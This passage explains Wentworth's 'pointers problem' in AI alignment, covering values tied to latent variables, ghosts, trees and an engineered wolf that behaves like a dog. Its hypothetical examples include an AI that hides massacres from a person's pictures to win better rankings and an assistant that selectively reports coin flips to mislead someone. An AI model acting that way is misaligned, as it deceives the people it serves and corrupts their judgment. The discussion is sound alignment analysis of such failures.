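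People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone may hope that a person who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out. This difference matters most when somebody else acts on a person's behalf. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but often doesn't notice a massacre that the pictures leave out, so the AI may learn to keep massacres out of the news.

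Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2. A person wants it to be 0.8, but it is 0.2. An assistant flips the coin ten times, gets two heads and reports only those two flips. If the person takes the report for a fair sample, their probability that the coin has the higher bias rises from 0.5 to about 0.94, which raises their expected utility even though the coin hasn't changed.

An assistant can pursue a latent variable's true value only if the variable has one. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy. If there are no ghosts, no state of the world can fulfill or frustrate that wish. An AI that adopted this person's model would make bad predictions, and one that used a better model would have no variable that the wish applied to. The *pointers problem* is Wentworth's name for the task of finding what, if anything, a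 latent variable corresponds to in the world or in another model.

He is more hopeful about trees. A visitor with a completely different model could still discover that examining one tree gives information about others, because the pattern has predictive power. If "tree" is a natural latent and the old and new models make the same predictions, the translation results support him, and a wish about trees keeps its meaning. But someone who believes in ghosts expects noises and apparitions that a better model doesn't predict. The guarantee therefore fails where a person's model was wrong, which is where they would most need help translating their wishes into the better model.

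Even when a concept refers to a real kind, a new model can make a person's wishes about it ambiguous. Suppose a person wants dogs to thrive, and every animal they have met that descended from dogs has also behaved like one. If the new model has separate variables for ancestry and behaviour, the old wish covers animals with both properties and excludes animals with neither, but it doesn't settle what to do about an engineered wolf that behaves exactly like a dog. No observation can settle this either, because the question is what the person wants, not what will happen. The ambiguity hardly matters while such wolves are rare, but a powerful enough assistant could breed millions of them. A follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* gives the general reason for concern, which is that an approximation of what someone values is almost never good enough once something optimises it hard.

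A wish stated in fixed symbols can still differ from what the person wanted. If atomism is right, "dog" stands for a kind of animal whatever the person believes about it, and the engineered wolf presumably isn't one. That settles what the word refers to, but the person may have cared about the behaviour all along and had no reason to separate it from the ancestry.

One response is to let the person decide how to extend the wish, since they may have preferences about this too. But they can only do so once they understand the new model. Someone from before modern biology would have to learn what genetic engineering is before they could say whether the wolf should count, and learning it might change what they want.
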